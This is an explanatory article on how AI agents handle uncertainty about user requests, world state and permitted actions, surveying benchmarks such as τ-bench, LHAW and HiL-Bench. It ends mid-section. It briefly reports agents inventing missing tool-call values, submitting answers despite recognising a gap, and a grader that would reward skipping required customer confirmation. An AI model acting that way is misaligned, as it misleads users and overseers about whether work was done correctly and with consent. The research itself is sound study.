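# Uncertainty in AI agents about requests, environment states and valid actions

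## What can an AI agent be uncertain about when it acts on a request?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions and responding to the result of each one. Most agents today are built around a large language model, the kind of program that answers questions in a chat window. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses air travel to illustrate the difference between the two. A language model can explain how to book a flight, while an agent goes to the airline's website, fills in the forms and buys the ticket.

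An agent acting for someone can be uncertain about the request (what the person wants), the environment state (the facts that bear on the task, such as which ticket the person holds) and the valid actions (which actions are possible, allowed or correct). Most research on uncertainty in language models has instead dealt with how far to trust a single piece of text a model has produced.

### From answering to acting

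A system that answers one question returns text in response to a single prompt, whereas an agent works in a loop. The agent reads the request, takes an action, receives an observation, and chooses the next action with the full history available, until the task is finished or the user ends the conversation. Actions are either messages to the user or tool calls, which are structured commands (search for flights, cancel a reservation) that another program executes. Observations are the user's replies and the tools' outputs. The full sequence of actions and observations on one task is a run, or trajectory.

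Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty assume that no new information arrives after the first prompt. Agents, however, rely on getting new information as they work. The paper's example is a flight-booking agent that has to decide whether to finalise a reservation or first ask about dates, budget and layovers. If the agent is unsure early in the run, it has a reason to seek more information, and one question or database query may remove the doubt entirely.

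Mistakes also have different consequences when an agent acts in a loop. A reader can ignore a wrong answer, but a wrong booking has already charged someone's card by the time anyone notices it. An agent that opens the wrong reservation at its second step may also keep working on that reservation, even if its later reasoning is sound.

### A missed Friday flight

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's agent: "I can't make my Friday flight, please sort it out." To make the case definite, let the airline have the rules that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote for a simulated airline. (τ-bench, or tau-bench, is a test of customer-service agents.)

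The request is ambiguous. The customer may want to take a later flight or to cancel for a refund. Less obviously, "sort it out" could mean that the customer wants their brother to take the seat, since this airline lets customers change the names on a reservation, though not the number of passengers.

The agent can also be uncertain about the environment state. The customer may have two reservations with a flight on Friday. The ticket may be basic economy, economy or business, and the customer may have bought it last night or in March, with or without travel insurance. All of this is in the airline's database, but the agent can't see it until it calls a tool.

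What the agent may do depends on those facts. It can move any ticket except basic economy to another flight, as long as the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same. Any customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, a business passenger can still cancel, but an economy or basic economy passenger needs travel insurance and a reason it covers, which means health or weather. The customer's reason for missing Friday's flight therefore matters, because the insurance covers flu but not a wedding.

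The airline's software enforces only some of these rules. If the agent enters a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the call fails with an error message. If the agent moves a basic economy ticket to another flight, the call succeeds and writes a forbidden change to the airline's database. The written rules are also incomplete. Any ticket, including basic economy, can move to a different cabin, but no rule settles whether a basic economy ticket that the customer has upgraded to economy can then change flights.

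Even when the agent has all the facts and the customer has explained everything, the language model can still make a mistake, such as miscounting the 24 hours or overlooking a rule it has been given. The fourth unknown is whether the model's own reasoning is right, and an estimate of this is called output uncertainty. Researchers usually base the estimate on the probabilities the model gives to its words, on repeated samples or on the model's stated confidence. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in a simulated shop. In 55% of them, the agent had put a wrong value into a tool call or given the customer wrong or incomplete information. In one, the customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter, and the agent failed to pick out the one lamp in stock that fitted, although it could search the catalogue.

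### Beliefs about a hidden state

Decision theory has a standard model of an agent that must act without seeing everything: the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its parts, with the flight as illustration, are these:

- *S*, the set of possible states of the world. One state is "basic economy, bought in March, no insurance".
- *A*, the set of actions, such as looking up the reservation, asking the customer something, or cancelling.
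- *O*, the set of observations, such as a reply from the customer or a record from the database.
- *T*(s′ | s, a), the transition probabilities: how likely action a is to take the world from state s to state s′. Cancelling changes the reservation, and looking it up changes nothing.
- *Z*(o | s′, a), the observation probabilities: how likely the agent is to observe o if it took action a and the world is now in state s′.
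- *R*(s, a), the reward: a number for how good it is to take action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A full specification also includes a starting distribution over states and a time horizon.

The agent never sees s itself. It holds a belief b, which is a probability for each possible state given everything it has observed so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

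b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each new state, based on the old belief and the possible effects of the action. Multiplying by Z then gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In a made-up example with two possible states, the agent starts by giving basic economy a probability of 0.4 and economy 0.6. It asks about the ticket, and the customer replies that it was the cheapest one on offer. In this example, 80% of basic economy customers would say so, compared with 20% of economy customers. Asking doesn't change the fare, so the old belief carries over into the calculation. Basic economy gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and economy gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Dividing 0.32 by the total, 0.44, gives basic economy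 a new probability of about 0.73. If the agent instead opens the reservation, and the record is accurate, Z is 1 for the true fare and 0 for the other, so the agent becomes certain of the fare.

In this model, an action can be worth taking purely for the information it provides. Opening the reservation doesn't directly help the customer, but the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, will often start there. That policy is hard to calculate, because nobody has measured how often basic economy passengers call their ticket the cheapest, and most problems of realistic size are too large to solve exactly. An agent built on a language model normally chooses actions based on the text of the run so far, without keeping a table of probabilities. The theory allows this, since a policy can map histories directly to actions, but the agent then has no explicit belief that anyone can inspect.

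A deeper mismatch is that the state is hidden in the model, but the agent is assumed to know the reward function R and the action set A. Textbook classifications of uncertainty have the same limitation. The section on uncertainty in *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* has two dimensions, one for what the agent can sense and one for the effects of its actions. Neither covers an agent that does not know what it is supposed to achieve or what it may do.

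Neither assumption holds for real requests. Two customers can send the same sentence about Friday, and cancelling can be right for one and badly wrong for the other, so the words do not determine R. A well-known repair is to make the customer's wish part of the hidden state. R is then a known function of the booking and the wish together, and the agent can update its belief about the wish as it does about the fare. The repair works if somebody can list the possible wishes in advance and give each a starting probability, which is easy for "change or cancel" but much harder for "sort it out". A modeller who never thought of the brother has in effect given that possibility a probability of zero, which no later observation can raise.

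The modeller can repair the action set in a similar way, by putting every tool call into A and giving the forbidden ones a large negative reward. This assumes a complete rulebook and complete knowledge of what each call does, but the question about the upgraded ticket shows how easily a rulebook can fail to cover a case.

### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a belief is. For an unknown X with possible values x,

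H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. If "change" and "cancel" are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have. At 90% to 10% it is 0.47 bits, and at certainty it is zero.

Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the average reduction in the entropy of X from learning Y. In the fare example, the starting belief of 0.4 for basic economy and 0.6 against it has an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the customer calls the ticket the cheapest on offer, which happens with probability 0.44, the probability of basic economy rises to 0.73 and 0.85 bits remain. If the customer does not, it falls to 0.14 and 0.59 bits remain. The conditional entropy is the weighted average, 0.44 × 0.85 + 0.56 × 0.59, or about 0.70 bits. The customer's reply therefore removes 0.27 bits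 of uncertainty about the fare on average, while an accurate database record removes all 0.97.

Uncertainty measured in bits doesn't reflect the stakes. If a customer is equally likely to want an aisle seat or a window seat, the agent has one bit of uncertainty, and it has the same amount if the customer is equally likely to want to cancel the ticket or keep it.

Entropies also add up along a sequence, since H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X). Oh and colleagues use this chain rule to split the uncertainty of a whole run into one term for the task and opening request, plus a term for each action the agent takes and each observation that follows. Most methods for single questions keep only one such term, the uncertainty of the answer given the question.

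The entropy of a language model's distribution over next actions measures how spread out the probability is across those actions, not how ambiguous the request is. An agent can assign 99% probability to cancelling even when nothing in the conversation favours cancelling over changing.

### The τ-bench tests

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from τ-bench and its successors, which began at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Yao and colleagues published the first version in 2024, with 115 tasks in a simulated shop and 50 at the simulated airline. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets the written policy and a set of tools. A second language model plays the customer. Its instructions, which the agent never sees, describe who the customer is, what they want and what they would settle for. Neither side sees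 the database directly, and the customer does not see the agent's tool calls.

When the conversation ends, a program scores the agent by comparing the database with the one correct final state and checking that the agent's messages contained any facts the customer needed. The steps the agent took do not affect the score, so an agent that processed a return without first getting the customer's explicit yes would break the policy but could still get full marks, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

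They also introduced pass^k, which measures consistency as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Three successes in four runs give a pass^1 of 0.75 and a pass^2 of 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61% in the shop and a pass^8 of roughly 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

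Those scores are out of date. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the tests into Japanese in *J-tau*. They also ran recent models on the English originals, after correcting an error in how the test adds up scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 87% of airline runs, 81% of shop runs and 85% of runs in a telephone-support domain added later. In 2024, GPT-4o had succeeded in 35% of airline runs.

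The telephone-support tasks come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which the customer also acts. The agent can switch on roaming in the company's system, but only the customer can take the phone out of airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* models this as a decentralised POMDP, in which agent and customer each have their own actions and observations and neither sees the whole state. For comparison, Barres and colleagues gave the agent the customer's tools and a written summary of the problem. The success rate was 18 points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini than when they had to work through a customer.

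Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes τ³-bench, released in March 2026, as an extension to company documents and to voice. *τ-Voice* has 278 spoken tasks, with accents, noise and interruptions. The documents part is more relevant to valid actions. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a simulated bank in which the agent starts with 14 tools, while another 51 appear only in a set of 698 documents. Until the agent finds the right page, it cannot take the action and may not know that the action exists. In the formal model, the action set grows as the agent reads, which a textbook POMDP does not allow. The best score at release was 25.5%. Even when the agents received exactly the documents they needed, the best one reached only about 40%, so finding the tools was only part of the difficulty.

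For the study of uncertainty, the main limitation of τ-bench is that every task must have exactly one correct outcome so that it can be scored. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote the customer's instructions until they were sure that no ambiguity remained. The agent still has to find out what the customer wants through conversation, but the customer always wants something definite. A customer who hasn't made up their mind, or who would be equally happy with two solutions, does not fit the format.

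Some ambiguity remained anyway. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, yet Yano and colleagues still found about 10% of the airline and shop tasks invalid. In one kind of invalid task, the customer has several payment cards and the instruction doesn't say which to use, so the agent has to guess. On the English airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 95% of runs on sound tasks and 28% on faulty ones. Only six tasks were faulty, with three runs each, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the model. Underspecified requests were treated here as defects in the test and removed.

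The simulated customers are also too helpful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent that the simulators used. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. A simulator tends to open with a full name, an email address and an order number, whereas a person is more likely to ask for help with a return and give a first name. The people in this study knew what they wanted because they had written instructions, so real customers may well be vaguer still. The participants also judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic score marked as failures.

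In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), the newest benchmark in the family, the agent under test has to build a customer-service agent for a client, using the client's documents and answers. The benchmark's designers put every policy fact in at least one document or gave it to the client, and they checked the documents for consistency, because otherwise nobody could grade the result. They acknowledge that in real projects requirements go unwritten or contradict one another, and that part of the job is finding gaps in a specification, which their test leaves out.

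## How does a request leave open what the user wants?

When building τ-bench, researchers treated unclear requests as faults and rewrote them. Other researchers make requests unclear on purpose to see whether the agent asks for clarification, guesses, or fails to notice that the request is unclear.

### Ambiguity and underspecification

A request is ambiguous if it has several readings and the agent could carry out any of them. An airline customer who asks to move to "the flight on 5/6" may mean 5 June or 6 May, and there may be seats on both days. A request is underspecified if it lacks information that the agent needs to do what the user wants. "Book me a flight to Chicago" has one meaning but gives no date.

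Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *LHAW*. They call a request ambiguous if it can lead to several different but complete answers, and underspecified if nobody can fulfill it without first getting the missing information. In practice the distinction is less clear, because an agent that isn't given a date can still pick one and buy the ticket. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier test, NoisyToolBench, in which agents tended to make up missing values for their tool calls instead of asking for them.

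An agent is more likely to notice missing information than ambiguous information. If a booking request leaves out the date, the agent finds the gap as soon as it fills in the form. An ambiguous date is easier to miss because the agent can enter the first interpretation that comes to mind without getting an error.

Whether a request is ambiguous also depends on the surroundings. "Pick up the cup" is clear in a kitchen with one cup but ambiguous in one with three, as Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *AmbiK*, a set of written tasks for a kitchen robot. So an agent may have to look around before it can tell that a request is ambiguous.

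### Why people leave things out

Much of what people omit is context they expect the listener to share. Ivanova and colleagues base their expectations of a robot on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs. Someone who asks for a salad doesn't add that the vegetables need washing, but would be expected to say so if they wanted them unwashed. The agent can take such an omission as a request for the usual thing, and asking about it would only annoy the user.

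People also leave things out because they don't know what the task requires. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that users may lack the time or the domain knowledge to specify everything. A customer who has never read the airline's cancellation rules has no reason to mention that they have flu, even though the refund depends on it.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tried to measure how much this matters. They had a language model rewrite each of 74 web tasks four times, each in the voice of a different person, from domain experts to retired people with little technical background. Nine agents met an average of 69% of a task's requirements with the original wording and 44% with the rewritten requests. Requirements the user never mentioned were the main cause in 23% of the cases where agents lost points on older users' requests, compared with 6% for experts.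 A language model imitated these users, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

Across all four groups, the agent worked on the things the user asked for but got at least one wrong in 60% of the cases that lost points. Omissions accounted for only 17%. In another 11%, the user had asked the agent to stop for a review or a draft, and the automatic check counted the stop as a failure.

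Sometimes the user hasn't yet decided what they want. A customer may write "sort it out" because they haven't seen the later flights, and can't say whether arriving at midnight is better than a refund until someone tells them the price. The agent can't resolve this by asking "what would you like?", so it has to look up the options and offer them. Ivanova and colleagues mention a milder case, "Bring me something sweet", where several things would do equally well, but they leave such requests out. Each of their tasks has a single intended reading. In the other tests in this section, the user also has a definite answer, so these tests cover shared context and missing knowledge better than unformed preferences.

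### Deleting information from finished tasks

LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows) comes from Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI models. It is a procedure for turning any well-specified task into an underspecified one. Pu and colleagues studied failures on office tasks and settled on four kinds of information that can be missing:

- **Goal:** what to produce, or what counts as finished. "Write the summary" doesn't give the subject, the reader or the length.
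- **Constraint:** rules, limits and methods. "List top customers" leaves open whether to rank them by revenue or by something else.
- **Input:** where the data or the tool is. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't identify the dataset.
- **Context:** background that the user takes for granted. "Send the report to the team" assumes that the agent knows which team, and whether to use email or chat.

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first reads the full instructions and marks the segments that someone could remove. It gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures whether a wrong value would make the task fail, and guessability measures whether the agent could recover the value without being told. The priority for removal is

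criticality × (1 − guessability).

A required name for the output file, which the agent can't work out, gets a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The model then rewrites the instructions without one or two of the high-priority segments.

The scores are only the model's guesses about what matters, so Pu and colleagues also run agents several times on each rewritten task, or variant. They record each run's terminal state, the list of checkpoints the agent passed and failed. If no run succeeds, the variant is outcome-critical. If at least one run succeeds but the terminal states differ, it is divergent. If every run succeeds and ends in the same state, it is benign, because the agent reliably filled the gap.

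Some deletions produce a different but coherent task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", and an agent that returns everyone has done what it was told. When all runs fail in the same way, Pu and colleagues use another language model to check whether the agents completed the task as rewritten, and discard the variant if they did.

The published set has 285 variants: 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many outside tools; 85 from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company; and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real code. Of these, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Pu and colleagues chose roughly these proportions in advance, so the numbers don't show how often omissions matter in real requests.

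On MCP-Atlas, 38 variants lost one segment and 62 lost two. The scores below are pass@3, the percentage of tasks on which at least one of three runs succeeded. This is much more lenient than pass^3. In the columns marked "can ask", the agent had a tool for asking a simulated user questions.

| Model | Full instructions | One segment removed | One removed, can ask | Two removed | Two removed, can ask |
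|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

Three of the models score exactly 100 with full instructions because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those three had solved at least once. A fresh set of runs would probably have scored a little lower, so the table slightly overstates how far scores drop without full instructions. But the drop is far too large for this selection of tasks to explain.

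Asking helped every model, but none reached its score with full instructions, even though the simulated user had all the missing information. The gains were generally larger with two segments removed. Pu and colleagues suggest this is because the user had more to tell. Two missing segments may also be easier to notice than one.

The models differed widely in how often they asked questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On the code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A language model judge found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained any question, the highest rate of the five models. Gemini 3 Flash asked too little most often, at 31%.

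On the code repairs, frequent asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 did not improve. Both models gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions.

How an agent asks questions also depends on what it is told about the user. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when told that the user was in a live session and waiting to help. It asked 124 when told that the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Its questions also helped less in the second case, raising the share of checkpoints passed by 17 points instead of 26.

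### Vague words and missing words

Pu and colleagues also compared deletion with two softer ways of hiding information. In one of their tasks, the agent has to colour the header cells of a spreadsheet sky blue, and the request includes the exact colour code. Deletion leaves "Change the background color of top-header cells". In the vague version, the colour is "a specific shade of blue", and in the generic version it is "an appropriate color".

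On 233 candidate variants from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 30% after deletion, 28% with generic wording and 19% with vague wording. Pu and colleagues argue that phrases like "the file" lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas a complete deletion may let them recognise that something is missing. This is plausible because "Save it to the file" is a complete sentence and "the" implies that the listener already knows which file, so the wording doesn't prompt the agent to find out which one is meant. However, the comparison used only one model, and it measured success, so it doesn't directly show that vague wording made the agent less aware of the gap.

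Huang and colleagues found that missing information did more harm than ambiguous information in every comparison, which looks like the opposite result. They wrote one complete version of each of 48 tasks and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with its context and carry out its tool calls. Over 20,160 runs, agents succeeded 25% of the time with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing one. They succeeded 28% of the time with ambiguous context and 19% with missing context.

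The two results are compatible if the wording of a request matters less than the clues it gives. In AM-Bench, an ambiguous request often narrows the choice. An agent that has to provide "a suitable summary" of a file has a fair chance of providing the right one, and a better chance than an agent given only the file's name. "A specific shade of blue" also narrows the choice, but not nearly enough to identify one colour code among thousands.

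AM-Bench also provides some support for the idea that people and agents notice missing information more easily than ambiguous information. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. The estimated success rate rose by 24 points to 37% when the goal was missing, but by only 7 points to 32% when it was ambiguous. The most likely reason is that agents asked far more often when the goal was missing. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question recovers everything the request left out.

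The results were different for constraints. When a rule was missing from the instructions, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with complete instructions, but none of the 2,880 runs counted as a success because every agent that finished had broken the missing rule. This is partly due to the scoring, since an agent can hardly ask about a prohibition it has no reason to suspect. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because some sign of the rule remains. In that version, agents finished 72% of runs and succeeded in 34%.

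### How far the LHAW labels hold

A label such as "benign" depends on the agents that Pu and colleagues used as well as on the request. On SWE-Bench Pro, the 31 outcome-critical variants should be impossible without the missing information, yet Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them without asking anything. Gemini 3 Flash solved 39%, Gemini 3 Pro 26% and GPT-5.2 none. GPT-5.2 also solved all of the divergent and all of the benign variants. Together, its results are what one would expect if its own runs had supplied the labels. Missing information that stops one model may not stop another, and the set will go out of date as models get better at guessing.

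With only three runs per variant, chance can affect the results. An agent that guesses correctly 30% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing all three runs, which makes the variant look outcome-critical. An agent that guesses correctly 70% of the time has the same chance of succeeding in all three.

A more serious problem is that success means agreement with the original task, which an agent can reach by luck or by following the most common convention. That is fine if the person who wrote the request wanted the conventional thing. But another user could send the same shortened request and want something else, so the benign label shows only that the agent's default matched what one user wanted.

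The gaps are artificial. In the spreadsheet example, deleting the words "horizontally centered" left an instruction to make sure that all cell values "are in their cells", which no one would write. In another example, the agent is supposed to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. Removing the calculation from the instructions still leaves a request for a spreadsheet called "april-payroll" with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", so the agent can infer what to calculate. People omit what seems obvious to them or what they never thought of, and neither is likely to be the segment that a language model ranks as most critical.

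Pu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure changes only the instructions, so an agent can sometimes find the missing information by exploring. For example, if the request omits a file path and the folder contains only one file, the agent is uncertain about the environment and can find the file without asking the user. LHAW counts a request as underspecified whether or not the agent can find the missing information this way.

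The simulated user is also unusually easy to deal with. It has the original instructions, always answers questions about the deleted parts correctly, and tells the agent to use its best judgement about everything else. By contrast, people who played the customer in τ-bench tasks tended to give their information in pieces.

Simulated users can also mislead agents by saying too much. When Li and colleagues forced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on one group of tasks with the original, complete instructions fell from 58% to 47%. The simulated user had answered with requirements that were not in the task. To prevent this, *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which coding agents question a simulated client, has another model check every reply for accuracy, completeness and scope before the agent receives it. This makes the scores more reliable, but it also means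 the client never gives a wrong or confusing answer.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, also from Scale AI, had human specialists create the gaps. The specialists put three to five "blockers" into each of 150 software repairs and 150 questions that an agent must answer by writing a database query in SQL. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, such as the cutoff for "quick" in a question about "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which people define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California that names schools in the south.

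The specialists had to make sure nobody could guess or look up the answers. They rejected any blocker with a conventional solution, such as retrying a failed connection three times. When the reference models could not ask questions, they could solve at most 5% of the tasks.

Agents can discover most blockers only after they start work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases, it asked about 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore them. A test that gives an agent only the opening request would miss most of these blockers.

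The benchmark penalises both missed questions and needless ones. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers, and four of the questions each settle a different blocker, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%. Its Ask-F1 is therefore 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or about 15%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%, which is far too high for an agent that asked a colleague 46 useless questions.

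The early results were poor. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass@3 of 91% when it received all the answers in advance and 39% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. On the software tasks, no model in the main comparison got above 10%. The GPT models asked few questions, and slightly over half of those were relevant. Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck, but in some failed runs it said so in its reasoning and submitted an answer anyway, so noticing a gap and acting on it are evidently separate abilities.

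Training can improve the questions an agent asks. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final bonus based on the share of blockers found. Precision, recall and task success all rose on new tasks. Training only on database questions also improved the model's questions about software, and vice versa, so what it learned was not specific to either subject.

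HiL-Bench avoids LHAW's problem of gaps that a clever agent can guess by making every gap unguessable. But every task has at least three blockers, so the agent always needs to ask questions. An agent could do well on the benchmark and still pester people about clear requests. The scoring also treats a question as irrelevant if it doesn't match a gap on the specialists' list, even if a careful colleague might reasonably have asked it.

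### Preferences, common sense and safety

Ivanova and colleagues sort ambiguous requests by the kind of knowledge needed to resolve them. Their dataset, AmbiK, has 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear version and an ambiguous one. In one pair, the robot has to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" in the clear version and "a mug" in the ambiguous one. The kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one. Only the user can resolve an ambiguity of preference like this one, so the robot should always ask.

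If a user asks for some bread to be toasted without naming an appliance, the robot should use common sense and choose the toaster without asking. Safety ambiguities include a request to heat chicken wings on an unspecified plate, which has to be microwave-safe. The robot should usually know this without asking, but a mistake could hurt someone, and Ivanova and colleagues consider an obvious question more acceptable here than in matters of common sense. Preferences make up 42% of the pairs, common sense 42.5% and safety 15.5%.

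Unlike LHAW and HiL-Bench, this classification gives a reason not to ask that doesn't depend on how well a particular model guesses. The scoring is cruder than the classification, because one of the main measures gives credit for asking only in preference tasks. A robot that asks whether a plate is safe to heat therefore scores no better than one that asks whether to use the toaster for toast.

The published results cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. With most of the methods tested, these models asked for clarification nearly always or nearly never, regardless of the type of ambiguity.

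*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) reuses 373 of the preference tasks and reports that the answers are inconsistent from one scenario to the next, because different annotators preferred different things. It therefore replaces the annotators with one invented person whose tastes never change. The inconsistency is a problem for a benchmark, but it also confirms that these requests leave the choice to the individual, so the robot could not have worked out which mug to use from general knowledge about kitchens.

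### How often current models ask

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen a great deal since the spring of 2026. The best combined pass@3 in the original paper was 29%, for GPT-5.5. In early December, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 80%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. These figures appear to be pass@3 too, since the ranking's scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex are within a point of the paper's. However, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 24% to 38% although the model was the same, so some of the progress may come from changes in how Scale AI runs the test. The pass rate also doesn't measure how many needless questions the agent asked.

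Agents are still better at doing a task than at finding out what the task is, though the gap has narrowed. Claude Opus 5 solves 99% of the fully specified repairs in the second version of SWE-Bench Pro, according to Scale Labs, and 57% of HiL-Bench. The two scores are only loosely comparable, because the agent ran in different harnesses and half of HiL-Bench is database questions.

HiL-Bench tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. Agents ask much less often when they get less encouragement. In AM-Bench, the average rate of asking over the six unclear versions of each task was between 8.5% and 10.7% in three of the four harnesses, and 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The harness affected the rate more than the model did.

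In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools and found that this behaviour is sensitive to the tools and instructions a model is given. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 7%, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7 had 3%. They then added their own question tool and firmer instructions, including the warning "you will fail this task if you do not ask". Codex's pass@3 rose to 53%. Claude Code reached only 15% with its best set of instructions, and it responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code than to orders to ask. How often a model asks therefore depends partly on developers' choices, so a single figure for GPT-5.5 would mean little.

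Some differences between models persist across harnesses. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague instructions for managing computer systems. Claude Haiku asked the user a question in 38% of runs in one harness and 45% in another, while DeepSeek-V4 did so in 1.7%. Agents asked more often when it was less clear which system or file the instruction referred to, according to the paper because a missing target gives the agent a definite question to ask. They did not ask more when the purpose was vague, or when a mistake could have affected more of the system. The latter is worrying, since people presumably most want to hear from an agent when a mistake could do a lot of damage.

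Making agents ask more questions doesn't by itself solve the problem. The nine agents in PersonaCUABench asked 609 questions, but only 24% concerned something the user had left out. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask before acting, its average score on the rewritten requests went from 43% to 42%. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which deals with ambiguous questions rather than long tasks, a strategy built around clarification reduced accuracy on one set of questions from 63% to 60%. Conversations more than doubled in length, and the average number of repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83. HiL-Bench rewards questions because every task has something important to ask about, whereas many of the questions in these two studies were irrelevant.

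Counting questions also misses agents that tell the user what they have assumed. For research assistants that write long reports, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes between asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing that anything was missing. If an agent writes "I have taken 5/6 to mean 5 June" at the top of a draft itinerary, the customer can correct it in a few seconds. If the agent has already bought the ticket, the same sentence comes too late. Most of the tests in this section would score the agent as having failed to ask in both cases.

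## What can an agent not know about the state of the world it acts in?

An airline customer can tell the agent whether "5/6" means May or June, but usually doesn't know whether a later flight still has seats. Seat availability is a fact about the environment, so the agent has to look it up, infer it or act without knowing it.

### Unseen, outdated, unreliable and random

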